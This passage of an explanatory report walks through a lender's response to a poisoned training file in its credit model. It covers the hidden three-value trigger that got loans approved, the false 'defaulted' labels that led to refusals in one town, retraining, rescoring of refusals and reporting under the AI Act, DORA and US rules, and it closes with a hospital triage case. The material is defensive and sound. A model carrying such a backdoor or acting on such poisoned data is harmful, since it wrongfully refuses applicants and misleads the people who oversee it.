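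The lender next stops retraining. The inventory shows that the broker's file went into four other models, so the lender freezes those too, and it keeps the automated pipeline from overwriting old versions. A fraud model, however, soon misses new frauds if nobody updates it. Brotcke makes a similar point about security models, which become much less effective if updates have to wait for approval. The lender could therefore keep retraining a fraud model but leave out the suspect records.

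The lender also needs another way to decide on loans the afternoon it suspends the credit model. It receives 480 applications each working day, and a loan officer can decide about 12, so deciding all of them by hand would take 40 officers, and the lender has nine. It can't use the previous version of the model, because that version was trained on the same broker's file. The lender therefore uses the benchmark, which was not trained on that file, and sends an application to an officer only if the benchmark and the suspended model disagree. They disagree on about one in ten, or 48 a day, which takes four officers. The benchmark is somewhat less accurate, so the lender also lowers the largest loan it will approve automatically.

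This works only because the benchmark was ready. Spain's AI authority recommends a contingency plan as part of monitoring, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. Kumar (2024), who heads cyber risk testing at BNP Paribas, argues in *Securing AI through Red Teaming* that red-team exercises make a bank better prepared by putting its incident response under stress. For this lender, rehearsing the plan might have shown that the benchmark had not run for a year, or that nobody in the lending department knew who could switch to it.

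### Tracing, retraining and deciding again

The data engineers search the training records for the three values and find 300 records that contain all of them. All 300 came from the broker and are labelled "repaid". A credit bureau has no record of most of these loans. This establishes that the records are false, but it doesn't yet show who at the broker was responsible or whether somebody tampered with the file on its way to the lender. The investigator compares the broker's copy of the file with the one the lender received, with help from the police if necessary.

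The attacker may have done more than one thing, so the team picks 100 of the broker's other 5,700 records at random and checks their labels with the bureau. Four borrowers labelled "defaulted" had repaid, and all four lived in the same town. A check of every record from that town finds 200 such cases. These false records had trained the model to refuse people in a place where a rival broker does most of its business. If the team had stopped after finding the trigger, it would have missed the harm to these applicants. The random sample had about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 200 false records.

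The lender then retrains the model without any of the data the broker supplied. This removes 4% of the data, but it is safer than removing only the 500 false records. Before committing to this choice, the lender checks that the model remains accurate for the kinds of borrower the broker served. The specialists then add the trigger to 400 applications that should fail and confirm that it no longer raises the approval rate. A validator who took no part in the investigation decides whether the new model can go into service.

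Correcting past decisions is harder than correcting the model. The old model has refused 30,000 of 81,600 applications since January. If the lender rescored these refusals with the new model, some would become approvals by chance, because even clean models trained with different random settings give different results for borderline applicants. The lender therefore trains ten clean models. All ten would approve 260 of the refused applicants, including 190 who live in the affected town. Between one and nine of the models would approve another 1,400.

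The 260 have the strongest claim to a new decision, and reviewing their applications would take one officer about 22 working days. The other 1,400 would take another 117. The lender reviews them as well, starting with the town. The poisoning probably made no difference to most of them, but some were surely refused because of it, and 117 days of work is small compared with the harm of a wrongful refusal. Some applicants will have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere, so the lawyer has to consider compensation.

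The lender also investigates each of the 40 approved loans and doesn't demand its money back based on the pattern alone, since an innocent borrower may have chosen an amount ending in 85 for home repairs.

### Reporting to authorities

While this work goes on, the lawyer has to decide which authorities to inform and when. At least three sets of rules may apply, none of them written mainly to deal with poisoned training data.

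Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the lender is a provider because it trained the credit model for its own use. It must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the lender needs more time, it can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

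A serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the Commission would count indirect harm, such as the denial of a loan because of a flawed AI assessment. The refusals in the town therefore probably have to be reported, especially if many of the people there belong to one ethnic minority. This reasoning doesn't extend to the loans approved with the trigger, which mainly cost the lender money. If other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of a system like this one, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights. The lender's duties under financial law may well be equivalent.

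The draft guidance is a poor fit for poisoning. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises it for assuming that an incident has one cause and happens once. The paper is about AI systems that affect one another, but a poisoned credit model also does harm gradually, through hundreds of refusals that each look ordinary. It is hard to say when the lender became aware of such an incident. The analyst found the pattern on 4 September, and the team found the refusals nine days later. It is safer to count from the earlier date and send a first report by 19 September.

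Article 73 also forbids a provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless it has told the authorities first. Untouched copies make this rule easy to follow. A team could break the rule by deleting the false records and retraining over the old model. A lender that had bought the model would still have a duty as deployer when it identified a serious incident, as Taylor Wessing (2025) points out, and would have to tell the vendor straight away.

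According to the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty starts on the same dates as the other high-risk rules. The guidelines still list the Commission's guidance on incidents as a draft.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology risks of financial firms. Firms have had to report major IT incidents since 17 January 2025, and may also report significant cyber threats voluntarily, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Major ICT-related Incidents and Significant Cyber Threats under DORA*. A regulation listed in CMS's *EC DORA delegated and implementing regulations* (2025) sets separate deadlines for a first notification, an intermediate report and a final report.

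DORA's definition suits gradual harm better than the Commission's draft guidance does. In the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke (2025), an incident can be "a series of linked events" that the firm did not plan and that compromise the security of its network and information systems. The security condition is clearly met if a hacker changed the broker's file inside the lender's database. If the broker sent false records through its usual channel, the lender could argue that its systems worked perfectly. Its supervisor could answer that a system which approves loans for anyone who knows a secret pattern is no longer secure. Eurofi's contributor adds that reporting under DORA is no longer limited to cyber incidents, so the absence of a hacker doesn't rule out a report. The incident must also be serious enough to count as major. If the lender concludes that it is not, a voluntary report would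 at least warn the central bank about the broker.

The American subsidiary uses the same credit model, so the lawyer must also consider the US rule. Under the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), a bank must tell its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious incident has occurred. Banking Exchange's *Federal agencies approve cyber-attack rules for US banking system* describes the threshold as a potential material impact. The rule counts the 36 hours from the bank's determination, although the article states that they run from the incident itself. In this poisoning case the two starting points are months apart, because the false file arrived months before anyone noticed it.

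| Rule | Latest time for the first report | Would this case qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after becoming aware, in most cases | Probably, because of the refusals |
| DORA | Set by a separate regulation | Only if false records count as a compromise of security and the incident is major |
| US notification rule | 36 hours after the bank determines that the incident qualifies | Probably not, if the subsidiary can go on lending |

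Because the rules set different tests, the lawyer should record the result of each one and the time of the decision, including decisions not to report. The Commission has proposed a single portal for several kinds of incident report, including those under DORA, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* explains. Financial firms doubted that it would simplify their obligations much, according to *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*. A portal could save the lender some typing, but the lender would still have to decide whether a poisoned file is a security incident.

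No rule in the table requires the lender to warn the broker's other customers, who may have trained models on the same false records. The lender can warn them through FS-ISAC once the investigators agree, and it should describe the pattern in the records precisely enough for another lender to search for it.

### A hospital without a model risk function

Suppose a hospital buys a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency, but has nobody whose job is to validate models. Its security team protects the network, its clinical engineers maintain equipment, and its doctors judge whether a product is useful. If the model starts ranking certain patients too low, each group can reasonably think another group is responsible for the problem.

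The hospital doesn't need to copy the lender's arrangements. Its clinical engineers already keep a list of equipment and could add AI models to it, along with each vendor's statement of where the training data came from. The medical director could have the authority to switch a model off. A shared laboratory makes more sense for testing than in-house specialists, because many hospitals buy the same products and few have access to the vendor's training pipeline. Whoever signs the contract needs the laboratory's advice beforehand, while the hospital can still ask for evidence about poisoning.

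Hospitals have one advantage over lenders because an error may show within hours. A senior nurse could assess 20 patients a day, or about 600 a month, without seeing the model's ranking, and then compare the results. If poisoning affected one patient in 500, a month's sample would have a 70% chance of including at least one of them, and the nurse would have a good chance of noticing if the model had placed a seriously ill patient near the end of the queue.

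The fallback is also simpler, because nurses can rank patients themselves. But they take longer, and on a busy night the delay could hurt more people than a backdoor that affects one patient in 500. The medical director might therefore keep the model running for a few hours, with a nurse checking every patient it ranks as less urgent, until more staff arrive.

A hospital that suspects an attack has to find the patients whom the model may have ranked too low, work out who could still come to harm, and call those people back first, because it cannot decide past cases again as a lender can. This requires matching the model's logs to the medical records, so the hospital should make sure in advance that it can do so.

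Its reporting duties also differ. The Commission's draft guidance counts a wrong medical analysis as a cause of harm even if a doctor made the final decision. But for AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries come under the rules for medical devices, so the person who already reports faulty equipment should also know how to report an injury involving an AI model. That person should also know that a vendor's routine update could erase the version that caused the harm.
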